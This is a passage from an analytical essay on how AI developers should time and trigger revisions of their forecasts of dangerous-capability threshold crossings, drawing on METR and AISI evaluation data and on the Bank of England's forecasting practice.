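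Anyone applying the test to risk thresholds has to include the questions where a model crossed the threshold. The honest forecaster in the table revised by about −9, −11 and −13 points, and would look biased to someone who studied only thresholds that no model had crossed. The test also requires questions with fixed dates, since a rolling forecast can correctly rise at every revision as its window moves into more dangerous months.

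### What a few revisions can prove

With two revisions a year, these tests take a long time to detect bias. If an honest forecaster's revisions are equally likely to go up or down, three in a row will go the same way a quarter of the time. The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier three times in a row in 2026, which by itself is very little evidence of bias, even ignoring the change in its milestone. Six in a row would go the same way only 3% of the time, but six revisions take three years. Detecting a moderate *b* of 0.3 would take roughly 45 pairs of successive revisions, or more than twenty years.

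Scores have the same weakness. If a company gives five unrelated crossings a 20% chance each, and those estimates are right, there is a 33% chance that none will happen (0.8⁵ = 33%). Seeing no crossings is therefore little evidence of whether 20% was right.

The obvious remedy is to pool results across companies and risks. If five companies each forecast four risks, there are 20 questions instead of one. But a single advance in training methods could bring many of the crossings forward together. For questions that are all correlated to the same degree, statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent questions as:

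*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation)

Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.3 between them provide about as much information as 3 independent questions. Pooling them still helps, but if all 20 forecast dates turn out to be too late, a single surprise could be the cause.

Scores are more informative when two forecasters, such as a company and an outside panel, answer the same questions. A sudden advance surprises both, so the difference between their scores depends less on luck. Companies can also add questions that settle quickly, such as what their models will score in the next round of tests. Anthropic's old policy required an informal version of this. Pretraining loss is another candidate, since it is a single measured number and Kaplan notes that researchers can use it to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. A company that forecast eight test results every quarter would have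 32 outcomes within a year. Those outcomes would be correlated, and skill at predicting test scores doesn't guarantee skill at predicting a threshold crossing two years away. But a company that repeatedly underestimated its next model's scores would have a reason to move its threshold forecast earlier, well before anyone could score that forecast directly.

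## Setting the interval and the early triggers

Once a company has worded its forecast, it has to decide how long to wait before the next reforecasting checkpoint. Reviews cost money, which is a reason to hold them rarely. But outdated forecasts lead to badly timed work, and a company that learns too late that a model is approaching a threshold can't finish its safeguards before the model reaches it.

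### Weighing reviews against errors

Suppose that news about AI arrives steadily, so that a forecast's error variance (its average squared error) grows by *s*² each month after a revision. After *T* months it has grown by *s*²*T*, and over the whole interval the growth averages half of that. Let each unit of variance cost the company *a* per month in badly timed work, and let each review cost *c*. The average monthly cost is then:

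cost = *a* × *s*² × *T*/2 + *c*/*T*

A longer interval raises the cost of errors and lowers the cost of reviews. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, so *a* × *s*²/2 − *c*/*T*² = 0, which gives:

*T* = √(2*c* ÷ (*a* × *s*²))

Suppose the invented company forecasts the date of a crossing, and the variance of the forecast error grows by one squared month each month. After four months, the forecast will typically be off by an extra two months. If each squared month of variance costs $10,000 a month and a review costs $80,000, the best interval is √(160,000 ÷ 10,000) = 4 months. Errors and reviews then cost an average of $20,000 a month each, for a total of $40,000 a month. With yearly reviews, the total would be about $67,000 a month.

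The company doesn't need precise figures, because an interval twice or half as long as the best one costs only 25% more. Changes in circumstances matter more, because they change the best interval. The interval should fall to two months if either cheaper forecasting cuts the price of a review to $20,000 or errors build up twice as fast.

Assuming steady news is optimistic for AI. If progress speeds up and stays fast, the errors all go in one direction, and the variance grows with the square of the time elapsed. When the error grows by *d* months each month, the average cost is *a* × *d*² × *T*²/3 + *c*/*T*, which is lowest at *T* = ∛(3*c* ÷ (2*a* × *d*²)). With the same costs and *d* = 1, the company should review every 2.3 months instead of every four.

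Both formulas treat forecasts that are too early and forecasts that are too late as equally bad. In practice, expecting a crossing too late is worse, because the company then has a dangerous model and no safeguards ready, whereas expecting it too early wastes some money on safeguards.

### Leaving time to build

The reasoning behind the safety buffer also limits the interval. If progress speeds up just after a review, the company finds out only at the next one, and still has to build the safeguards. So:

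interval + lead time ≤ shortest plausible time to the threshold

Suppose the best model is three doublings of some measured ability away from the threshold, each doubling takes at least four months, and the safeguards take seven months to build. The shortest plausible time to the threshold is 3 × 4 = 12 months, so the company has to review within 12 − 7 = 5 months. If a doubling could take only three months, the shortest time falls to nine months, and the review deadline falls from five months to two.

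Estimates of the doubling time are uncertain enough to change the review date. According to a blogger's log, *AGI Progress Journal*, METR's estimate of the doubling time of its time horizon, counting models since 2023, fell in February 2026 from 165.3 days to 122.6, with a range of 99.6 to 149.1. With three doublings to go and seven months of lead time, the review could wait about nine months under the old estimate, five under the new one, and less than three at the fast end of the range. The company should use the fast end, because the rule is meant to protect it when progress is quicker than expected.

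The interval also has to shrink as the model gets closer to the threshold. Suppose the company reviews after five months and finds that progress was slower than it feared, at six months per doubling. The model is now about 2.2 doublings from the threshold. If the pace could still quicken to four months per doubling, the model could reach the threshold in 8.7 months, so the next review is due in less than two months. Once the model is less than 1.75 doublings away, no interval is short enough, and the company should already be building.

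The interval should run from the date of the evidence, not the date of publication, so a company with a five-month interval that takes a month to publish has four months left. Most risk thresholds are described in words and have no scale on which to count doublings. For those, the company can take the shortest plausible time to a crossing from its published forecast, for example by using the date by which it sees a 5% chance of a crossing.

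### Why Anthropic doubled its interval

In October 2024, Anthropic moved from testing every three months to every six, after a round of tests finished three days late. It explained that its teams had used the extra days to improve *elicitation*, the work of getting a model's best performance, and that a longer interval would avoid rushing that work. Anthropic had reason to worry about elicitation, since some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

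This explanation is persuasive because a rushed test makes a model look weaker than it is, and any forecast based on that test will underestimate the risk. Anthropic also kept a trigger based on effective compute, so a large enough jump in compute would have brought the next tests forward.

But a round that runs three days over needs perhaps another week, and Anthropic added three months. In the same revision, it dropped the sixfold safety buffer because it couldn't predict growth with confidence, although a longer interval calls for a larger buffer. For the invented company, going from three months to six would raise the buffer from 18 points to 24. Anthropic did acknowledge the difficulty in its 2025 policy. It described forecasts of future test results as "open research questions" and hoped to improve them until it could rely on them in judging risk.

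On balance, the company had a good reason to spend longer on each round of tests, but this did not require it to wait longer between forecasts. It could have kept making a quick forecast every three months, based on whatever tests were available, and run the full tests every six. The six-month interval has also become riskier, because METR's time horizon doubled about once every six months at the 2024 pace and would double one and a half times at the pace METR estimated in February 2026.

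### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon measurements are the best public record for testing different intervals. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a set of over a hundred tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled professionals first attempt most of the tasks, and METR records how long they take when they succeed. It estimates the times for the remaining tasks. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%.

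The result describes the difficulty of the tasks, not the time models take to do them, which is usually much shorter than the time people take. Success also depends on more than a task's length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Time horizon measurements have become much less certain as models have improved, because METR has few very long tasks and the best models now complete most of them. Cotra (2026) gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warns that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable with its current tasks.

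### Testing the intervals on past data

In March 2025, Anthropic's policy used the ability to do a wide range of two- to eight-hour software tasks as an early checkpoint for automated research, so it matters when a forecaster at that time should have expected models to manage eight-hour tasks.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, estimated a time horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model of March 2025. It found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Getting from 50 minutes to 480 takes log₂(480 ÷ 50) = 3.26 doublings, or about 23 months at that rate, so the forecast would have been February 2027.

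Measured time horizons crossed the threshold a year earlier. Claude Opus 4.5 reached a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, the figure discussed in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). On February 20, 2026, METR added Opus 4.6, the first model with an estimated time horizon above eight hours.

Suppose the forecaster had worked for a company that needed seven months to build its safeguards, and had revised the forecast on a schedule, using only the data public at the time. A yearly revision in March 2026 would have come a few weeks after the crossing. A revision in September 2025 could have used GPT-5's time horizon of 137 minutes, from August, which left 1.81 doublings before the crossing. It could also have used a faster growth rate. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated on August 20 that the time horizon had doubled about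 every 135 days that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically.

| Revisions | Doubling time used | Forecast of the crossing | Safeguards ready | Delay after February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | February 2027 | February 2027 | 12 months |
| Every 12 months | 7 months | February 2027, until the March 2026 revision | October 2026 | 8 months |
| Every 6 months | 7 months | August 2026 | August 2026 | 6 months |
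| Every 6 months | 135 days | April 2026 | April 2026 | 2 months |

Shorter intervals helped, but the growth rate mattered at least as much. The forecaster could have made a good forecast in March 2025 and never revised it, since the METR paper already noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the possible faster rate at four months per doubling. At that rate, the March forecast would have been for April 2026, and the safeguards would have been ready about as soon as in the last row of the table.

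The company would have been ready in time only if it had revised its forecast even earlier and assumed a cautious growth rate. In June 2025 the best public figure was 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3, which METR had added in April. At four months per doubling, the crossing would fall around the start of February 2026, so the company would have begun building by July 2025 and finished just before Opus 4.6 appeared in METR's results.

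These are only a few forecasts of one crossing, and the eight-hour mark was chosen afterward. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 includes eight hours, so the true crossing could have come a little later, which would make the best September forecast even closer. METR also switched to a larger set of tasks during the period. A revision in August 2025 would not have looked obviously alarming. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that models might reach eight hours by then, and noted that they hadn't. In a discussion under *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), one reader took GPT-5's score at 80% success as strong evidence against the fastest forecasts.

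A forecast can fail within weeks. On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours. By March 5, Cotra thought this was much too conservative. The jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 had more than doubled the record in two and a half months. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong discussion, put the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months. No sensible schedule would include a checkpoint seven weeks after a forecast, so a trigger is needed to catch a change like this.

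### What a yearly review would have missed in 2026

Progress in AI hacking ability sped up so much that it undermined the schedule for reviewing it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that models complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026, and that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially beat both trends.

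Consider a company that is three doublings from a threshold and needs seven months of lead time. With November's estimate of an eight-month doubling time, it could wait 3 × 8 − 7 = 17 months between reviews, so a yearly review would have looked safe. Three months later, the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, which cut the interval to 3 × 4.7 − 7 ≈ 7 months.

AISI also runs *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks that a model tries to take over. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a 32-step attack called The Last Ones, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. That network was small and weakly defended, so AISI built harder ones.

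By December 1, two models had beaten the hardest network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both compromised it in every completed run, although it had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer". The models had their safeguards turned off, faced no active defenders and got extra starting access through a setup error, so the result doesn't mean that customers could do the same to a real company. Still, a forecaster who reviewed each January would have written in January 2026 that no model could take over the weak network, and the next review would have come after models had beaten the strong one.

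OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling faster at about the same time. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on text from the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits a line with one bend to the data. In that fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

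Forecasters disagree about what the bend means. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the delayed improvements then arrived together. If so, the rate should drop once the company has caught up. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape could be an artifact of the measurement. The post expresses doubt about this but notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text. Two indexes of what finished models can do also show no matching break in their trends. On December 5, METR tentatively suggested that this is because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

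This was a good reason to make a new forecast, though it doesn't settle how far the forecast should have moved. A company can conclude in an off-cycle revision that a surprising result changes little, and publish its reasons. In this case outsiders could not have asked for a revision, because they didn't see the data until OpenAI released it in November, nine months after the bend. A trigger that depends on private measurements works only if the company must announce when it has been met.

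### Choosing the triggers

Each kind of trigger misses something important:

| Trigger | What it can catch | What it misses | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Larger training runs, before they finish | Better algorithms, unless the company adjusts for them | With difficulty |
| Pretraining loss | Better models after initial training, whatever the cause | Gains from later training | Only if the company publishes its losses |
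| Jump in test scores | Gains from any source | Gains after models near the top of the scale | If an outside evaluator runs the test |
| Incident | Abilities that nobody tested for | Everything before the incident | Often |
| Release | New public models | Internal models and unannounced upgrades | Yes |

A trigger based on computation is the easiest to plan around, but it misses gains from better algorithms, as it did with Anthropic's models in 2026. Effective compute accounts for those gains. Anthropic used it for the fourfold trigger in its 2025 policy, but called the way to measure it an open research question.

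Pretraining loss avoids some of these problems but would have been nearly useless for the previous three years. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because almost all the progress came from later training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on loss would push companies to focus more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. That objection is weaker against a trigger, because a company has little reason to redesign its training just to avoid writing a forecast. A measure that is too crude for a limit can therefore still work as a trigger.

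Releases are public and have clear dates, but they don't track capability well. GPT-5.3-Codex came out after GPT-5.2 and had almost the same time horizon (390 minutes against 394), so a release trigger would have required a revision even though there was little to revise. A release trigger would also have missed the jump in capability when AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview without a new release. The newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and finished a second range, Cooling Tower, that no model had solved before.

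Incidents matter most when a model does something that was forecast for later. By then the ability already exists, so an incident trigger can't give early warning. Many incidents also concern safeguards rather than capabilities. The lapse in Anthropic's biological weapons filters, for example, was a reason to check its defenses, but it revealed little about when a model would reach a threshold.

A jump in test scores is the best single trigger, because the scores measure what the company is trying to forecast. But a trigger tied to only one test can miss an acceleration that shows up on others. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of its four measures, but not on the one built from WeirdML, where models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

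A test also stops measuring progress once a model completes nearly every task, because the score can't jump again however much better the next model is. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview have nearly reached that point on AISI's longest cyber tasks, even though AISI caps how much text they can process to keep the results comparable. METR has the same problem with software. In the full title of a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure." When a test its forecast depended on stops measuring progress, a company should treat that as a trigger in itself. The new forecast should be less certain until the company has a better test.

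### Combining dates and triggers

The company can also use the lead-time rule to trigger an early revision. Suppose it is three doublings from the threshold and has set its next checkpoint for five months from now. Two months later, a test shows that its newest model is only two doublings away. At four months per doubling, a model could reach the threshold in eight months. Waiting three months for the checkpoint and then building for seven would take ten, so the company has to revise its forecast now.

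A commitment that puts these pieces together might read:

> We will publish a new forecast for this threshold on the first day of January, April, July and October. We will publish an extra forecast within 30 days of a test result if the result falls outside the range we forecast, if it shows that waiting for the next scheduled date would leave too little time to build our safeguards, or if models complete nearly all of a test we rely on. An extra forecast does not postpone the next scheduled one.

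Quarterly revisions suit a company that is fairly close to a threshold. If the lead time is seven months and the fastest plausible doubling takes 100 days, quarterly revisions are safe until the company is about three doublings away. A company at least four doublings away could revise every six months. At about two doublings, a company should already be building, but it still needs the forecasts to judge whether it will finish in time.

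The 30 days should run from the test result, not from the company's conclusion about it as they do for internal models under Anthropic's policy. The scheduled dates should also stay in place. If a company could restart the clock by publishing an extra forecast in a good month, it would regain some control over when it published bad news.

The range for test results has to be wide enough to prevent constant alarms. If a company forecasts eight results a quarter and gives a 90% range for each, at least one will fall outside its range in 1 − 0.9⁸ = 57% of quarters, assuming that the results are independent and the ranges are accurate. Staff who have to write an extra forecast in most quarters will soon treat it as a formality. With 98% ranges, the figure falls to 15%. The largest surprises of 2026 would still have fallen outside these wider ranges, unless forecasters had made them wide enough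 to cover any result. Scoring the ranges would discourage forecasters from doing so.

The company should be able to shorten an interval at any time but lengthen one only at a scheduled checkpoint, where it should give its reasons and the new shortest plausible time to the threshold. Under that rule, Anthropic could still have moved from three months to six in 2024, but it would have had to show that six months left enough margin. That would have required growth predictions, which it had just admitted it couldn't make with confidence.

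## Running a forecast round: central banks

A company that has set its checkpoints needs a routine for producing a forecast by each one. Central banks have such routines because they have to set interest rates for the economy they expect. A change in rates takes many months to affect prices. The Bank of England publishes a new forecast every quarter, covering inflation, growth and unemployment over the next three years. Its staff spend five or six weeks on each one.

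### One round from start to finish

In July 2023 the Bank's board asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review how the Bank makes and uses its forecasts. As City AM's *Bank of England commits to ‘once in a generation’ reform* recalls, the Bank had repeatedly failed to anticipate the surge in inflation after Russia invaded Ukraine. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, describes the round that ended on November 2, 2023, part of which Bernanke watched from inside the Bank:

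| Time before publication | What happens |
|---|---|
| 5–6 weeks | The statistics office publishes the national accounts, and staff start updating the last forecast |
| About 5 weeks | Staff settle their estimates for the current quarter and the next |
| 3–4 weeks | Staff show a provisional forecast to the Monetary Policy Committee, the nine people who set interest rates |
| 1–3 weeks | Staff and committee members debate the main issues, and staff rework the forecast |
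| About 1 week | Staff stop collecting market prices, and the committee reviews a near-final draft |
| Final day | The Bank publishes the forecast, its interest rate decision and the minutes |

For the current quarter and the next, staff rely on recent data and short-term methods. For example, they forecast near-term inflation by adding up separate forecasts for many goods and services. For later quarters, they combine several economic models. The central one, COMPASS, describes how households and firms respond to one another and to interest rates.

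Staff and committee members then adjust the results using their judgment. In 2023, members thought inflation was affecting wages more strongly and for longer than the models showed, so they changed the forecasts for both inflation and wages. Staff keep a record of these adjustments and usually carry them into the next round.

The comparison with outcomes comes later. In November 2023 the Bank forecast that inflation would be back at its 2% target by the end of 2025, but inflation was still above 3% then.

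### Assumptions that nobody believed

The Bank's forecast is not necessarily what the committee thinks will happen. It rests on conditioning assumptions that come from outside. Staff take the future path of interest rates and energy prices largely from financial markets, and they take taxes and spending from the government's latest announcements. The committee therefore doesn't have to predict its own decisions, or the government's, in public. But Bernanke found three forecasts that probably differed from what the members themselves expected:

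| Forecast | What the Bank assumed | What people expected | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | The government would stop paying the wages of workers idled by the pandemic | An extension of the scheme | Unemployment too high |
| August 2022 | The government would not help households with rising energy bills | Some help | High inflation and a long recession |
| November 2022 | Interest rates would follow the path implied by market prices | The committee probably expected lower rates | A long recession, which never came |

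Central Banking's *What is forecasting for?* describes the result as a mixture of staff projections and committee views that potentially nobody believed.

Publishing the assumptions at least lets readers correct for them. According to the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), the forecast of November 5, 2026 used an oil price of $108 a barrel, which staff calculated by averaging market prices over the 15 working days to October 27. Financial News' *Energy bills push Bank of England to 8-1 rate rise* (2026) showed oil at about $97 on publication day, 10% lower. The Bank forecast inflation of 4.9% for the second quarter of 2027, mostly because of energy. A reader who knew about the $108 could tell that the forecast would probably prove a little high if oil stayed at $97.

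### Six rounds during the inflation surge

The Bank's quarterly reports show how its forecast for the peak of consumer price inflation moved:

| Forecast published | Expected peak | Expected date of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 4% | Around the turn of the year |
| November 2021 | About 5% | April 2022 |
| February 2022 | About 7.25% | April 2022 |
| May 2022 | Slightly over 10% | Last quarter of 2022 |
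| August 2022 | Just over 13% | Last quarter of 2022 |
| November 2022 | About 11% | Last quarter of 2022 |

UK inflation peaked at 11.1% in October 2022. The Bank of England had raised its forecast four times in a row, then lowered it after the government limited household energy bills.

The fixed calendar exposed these errors and limited how long each forecast stood, though it didn't prevent them. Someone who still relied on the August 2021 forecast a year later would have thought that inflation had peaked at 4% and was falling, when it was about 10% and rising.

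Four increases in a row might suggest that the Bank was reacting too slowly, but they can't establish it, because major shocks, including the invasion of Ukraine, arrived between rounds. Bernanke did find a reason to suspect it, however, when he looked at the Bank's procedures. Staff began each round with the previous forecast and made small changes to it, which works well in calm periods but can make them slow to recognize that something fundamental has changed. An AI developer could guard against this by having one or two forecasters start from the evidence without seeing the previous forecast.

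Other forecasters made errors of about the same size. Bernanke compared them using the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error, so large misses count heavily. These are the figures for inflation forecasts made a year ahead, in percentage points:

| Forecaster | 2015–2019 | April 2021 to September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 4.60 |
| Average of outside forecasters of UK inflation | 0.62 | 4.67 |
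| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 4.99 |
| Sweden's central bank | 0.38 | 5.01 |
| New Zealand's central bank | 0.65 | 4.22 |
| Norway's central bank | 1.02 | 3.63 |
| Bank of Canada | 0.41 | 3.07 |

Countries faced different shocks, so the fairest comparison is with outside forecasters of UK inflation. Their errors had a correlation of 0.97 with the Bank of England's. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (Coroneo, 2026) also found that the Bank's inflation forecasts had remained accurate relative to common benchmarks. These findings are reassuring about the Bank's competence, but an AI developer that checks its forecast against an outside panel may likewise find that both missed the same surprise.

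The Bank's elaborate process also improved accuracy less than one might expect. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) compares the Bank's inflation forecasts from 2015 to 2025 with those of a simple equation that uses only past inflation. One year ahead, the equation's typical error was about 20% larger than the Bank's, but two and three years ahead there was no difference. A similar equation predicted unemployment one year ahead better than the Bank did.

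A developer should therefore publish a simple trend forecast beside its experts' forecast. If the experts' forecast is repeatedly less accurate, the developer can spend less on it, although it may still want their reasoning to help choose safeguards.

### Finding out why a forecast was wrong

The Bank's forecasts from mid-2021 were more than 8 percentage points below the inflation peak. To find out why, staff reran their models with actual energy prices. They found that rising energy prices could explain about half the error, and other global factors most of the rest.

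Those shocks could not fully explain why the Bank's medium-term forecasts for inflation and wages were repeatedly too low after 2022, which suggests that the models were missing something. The Bank has also tended to overestimate unemployment since 2015. It had published more than 40 quarterly forecasts by August 2025, so regular revision alone doesn't remove a bias.

The same method would work for an AI developer. At its old pace of 2 points a month, the invented company would have expected a score of 44 in July, but the actual score was 56. Suppose the company had assumed in January that it would double its training computation by July, and in fact it quadrupled it. If it reruns its January method with the larger figure and gets 50, then:

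- error from the wrong training assumption: 50 − 44 = 6 points
- error left over: 56 − 50 = 6 points

The company's change of plan explains half of the miss. The other half is a reason to look for faults in its method, such as failing to account for better algorithms. Without the rerun, the company could blame the whole miss on the larger training run and keep using a method that underestimates progress.

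### What Bernanke criticized and what the Bank changed

Bernanke considered the Bank's software and models its most serious problem. Staff often had to move results from one model to another by hand. COMPASS assumed that people would always expect inflation to be 2% in the long run, which pulled its forecasts back toward the target. Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review* suggests that too much confidence in stable expectations probably led the Bank to treat the surge in inflation as temporary. A forecaster who assumes that AI progress must soon return to its old pace could make a similar mistake.

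The models were neglected partly because staff were so busy finishing each quarter's forecast that they had too little time to maintain their tools or study past errors. Frequent checkpoints would cause this problem sooner at a developer with a small forecasting team than they did at the Bank. This is another reason to alternate quick updates with full rounds. The developer should also set aside time after each full round to repair its methods.

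Bernanke also wanted the Bank to drop its *fan charts*, which show a forecast as a central line surrounded by widening probability bands. Staff based the width of the bands on past errors, but committee members could then widen or tilt them with little evidence, so the charts made the probabilities look more precise than they were. Few members of the public paid attention to the charts.

In place of the charts, Bernanke recommended showing past errors, describing the risks in words and publishing *scenarios*, alternative forecasts based on different assumptions. This advice doesn't fully apply to AI. A developer with a long lead time needs to know the chance of an early crossing, and it can't decide when to start building from a verbal warning about "upside risks". It should keep the probabilities but explain where they came from.

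The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all 12 of Bernanke's recommendations. *The Bernanke Review*, by Aikman and Barwell, collects responses from economists who follow the Bank. Among them, Robert Wood called Bernanke's review a huge missed opportunity, and Tomasz Wieladek warned that interest rate guidance based on scenarios might raise the return that investors demand for holding UK assets.

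*Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, 2025) describes the changes that followed. The committee now gives less weight to its central forecast and more to scenarios and other evidence. Since November 2025, each member has been able to explain their own view in the minutes. The Bank has kept its fan charts for now, but bases them only on past forecast errors. It used to present the central forecast as the committee's best collective judgment, but now a majority of members has to agree only that it is a "reasonable baseline".

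The Bank of England published a review of its forecast errors on January 23, 2026, shortly before its next forecast. Its February *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) included a section on the lessons.

A large shock soon tested the new arrangements. Taylor (2026), in *Report to the Treasury Select Committee*, says successive forecasts had shifted toward lower inflation up to February. LiveSquawk's *BoE On Hold As Narrow Vote Brings A March Ease Into Play* reported that the Bank's forecast that month was for inflation of 1.7% in 2027. War then broke out in the Middle East and energy prices soared. By November, the forecast for the second quarter of 2027 was 4.9%. Although the periods don't match exactly, the forecast had clearly risen by about three points in nine months, and better software could hardly have helped.

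The Bank of England's April 2026 *Monetary Policy Report*, the first after the war began, offered scenarios but no tables for a central forecast. The Bank could do this because the law requires a quarterly report but does not explicitly require a forecast. The Bank resumed its central forecast in July and published two scenarios beside it in November.

A central bank can honestly leave out its central forecast when nobody knows how a war will go. But an AI developer with the same freedom could leave out its forecast whenever the number was embarrassing. A commitment should therefore require a forecast at every checkpoint and let the developer express uncertainty by widening its range.

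### Who should own the forecast

The three big Western central banks give policymakers very different roles in their forecasts:

| Central bank | Who makes the published forecast | What policymakers do |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | Staff and the committee together | Negotiate changes; a majority must accept the result as reasonable |
| Federal Reserve | Each policymaker individually | Submit their own numbers, which the Fed publishes without names |
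| European Central Bank (ECB) | Staff | Make their own assessment of the risks, without approving the forecast |

The Fed's staff also make a forecast, but the Fed keeps it private for five years. The Fed's quarterly *Summary of Economic Projections* shows how much policymakers disagree, which a single agreed forecast would hide. But the individual forecasts are hard to compare because each policymaker assumes the interest rates they think appropriate. Two policymakers can forecast different inflation because they disagree about the economy or because they would set different rates.

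Employees of an AI developer could cause the same confusion if one assumed that training would pause and another assumed that it would continue at full speed. They should all forecast under the same stated plan.

Neither the Fed nor the ECB has overhauled this division of work as the Bank has. In June 2025 the ECB updated its strategy to give more attention to risks and scenarios. Its projections that September included tests of how energy prices and exchange rates would affect the results, as Dhami and colleagues note. The Fed revised its statement of longer-run goals in August 2025, but this did not change how it collects projections.

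The ECB's arrangement is the best one for an AI developer to copy. Executives who have promised investors a new model have a strong interest in a late forecast date, so they shouldn't be able to negotiate it, but they can publish a response if they disagree. The ECB probably had a different reason for its arrangement. Bernanke thinks the ECB and the Fed both leave forecasting to staff because their policy committees are too large and scattered to do it together.

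For a checkpoint on July 1, the developer's round might go like this:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 20 | Forecasters compare the last forecast with events and look for the causes of any errors |
| June 1 | Executives state the training plans that the forecasters should assume |
| June 10 | Forecasters stop accepting new test results |
| June 20 | Forecasters finish; executives may correct facts and write a response, but not change the numbers |
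| July 1 | The company publishes the forecast, assumptions, scenarios, error review and response |

The cut-off date gives forecasters time to check their work. If an important test result arrives after the cut-off, say on June 20, the company can mention it in a dated note and use its triggers to decide whether it needs an off-cycle revision. The gap between cut-off and publication should stay short, because much more than three weeks would take up a large part of a quarterly interval.

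### A threshold is crossed only once

The Bank gets a new inflation figure every month, so it soon learns whether its forecasts were accurate. A developer that publishes twice a year and sees a model cross the threshold after five years will have ten forecasts but only one outcome. The developer can learn faster by also checking the steps in its reasoning.

The Bank also checks its forecasts against early data. In November 2026, long before anyone could judge its forecast for 2027, it reported that rising energy costs had so far affected other prices less than it had expected in July, and that the economy had grown by 0.5% in the second quarter instead of the 0.3% it had forecast. A developer could check its forecasts of test scores, training computation and progress on safeguards in the same way.

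The Bank also benefits from having an outside body, the Office for National Statistics, produce the inflation figures, whereas AI developers mostly test their own models. Developers that copied the Bank's calendar without an outside evaluator would leave out one of the main reasons people can trust the Bank's record.

Some recorded outcomes also change later. Statisticians revise their estimates of economic growth for years, so where possible the Bank judges its growth forecasts against the figures available three years later. Similarly, the first tests of an AI model can miss abilities, so a developer should retest some of its older models and correct the record if one of them had already crossed the threshold.

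### Forecasting one's own actions

A central bank forecasts an economy that it is trying to change. Suppose it forecasts 5% inflation and raises interest rates in response, and inflation reaches only 3%. The forecast looks wrong because the policy worked. An AI developer could likewise forecast that it will cross a threshold in January, postpone a training run because of the forecast, and so not cross the threshold that month.

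Central banks state which policy they assume in their forecasts, but they choose it in different ways. The Bank of England uses the interest rates that markets expect, and has also published forecasts that hold the current rate constant. The central banks of Norway, Sweden and New Zealand publish forecasts of their own interest rates.

Bernanke left that option for the Bank to consider later. It would make the Bank's intentions clearer, but people might take the forecast as a promise. Staff at the three central banks said that markets understood the difference. (An explicit promise, such as the one the Bank tied to unemployment in 2013, is another matter.)

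A forecast based on the interest rates markets expect can send a useful signal. If it shows inflation still above 2% in three years, the Bank is hinting that rates will have to go higher. A developer could similarly say, "If we keep to our present training plan, a model will reach the threshold before our safeguards are ready," and everyone would then know that the plan has to change.

However, no market sets an expected path for a company's next training run, so the developer has to publish its own plan. It could protect commercial secrets by giving only a limit, such as no more than three times the effective compute of its largest model by the end of the year.

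The economist Lars Svensson, whose argument Bernanke cites, thinks that policymakers should compare forecasts under several policies and choose the one with the best expected result. The invented company could do this in July, when its best model scores 56 and its threshold is 80. If it starts work on safeguards at once, they will be ready in January:

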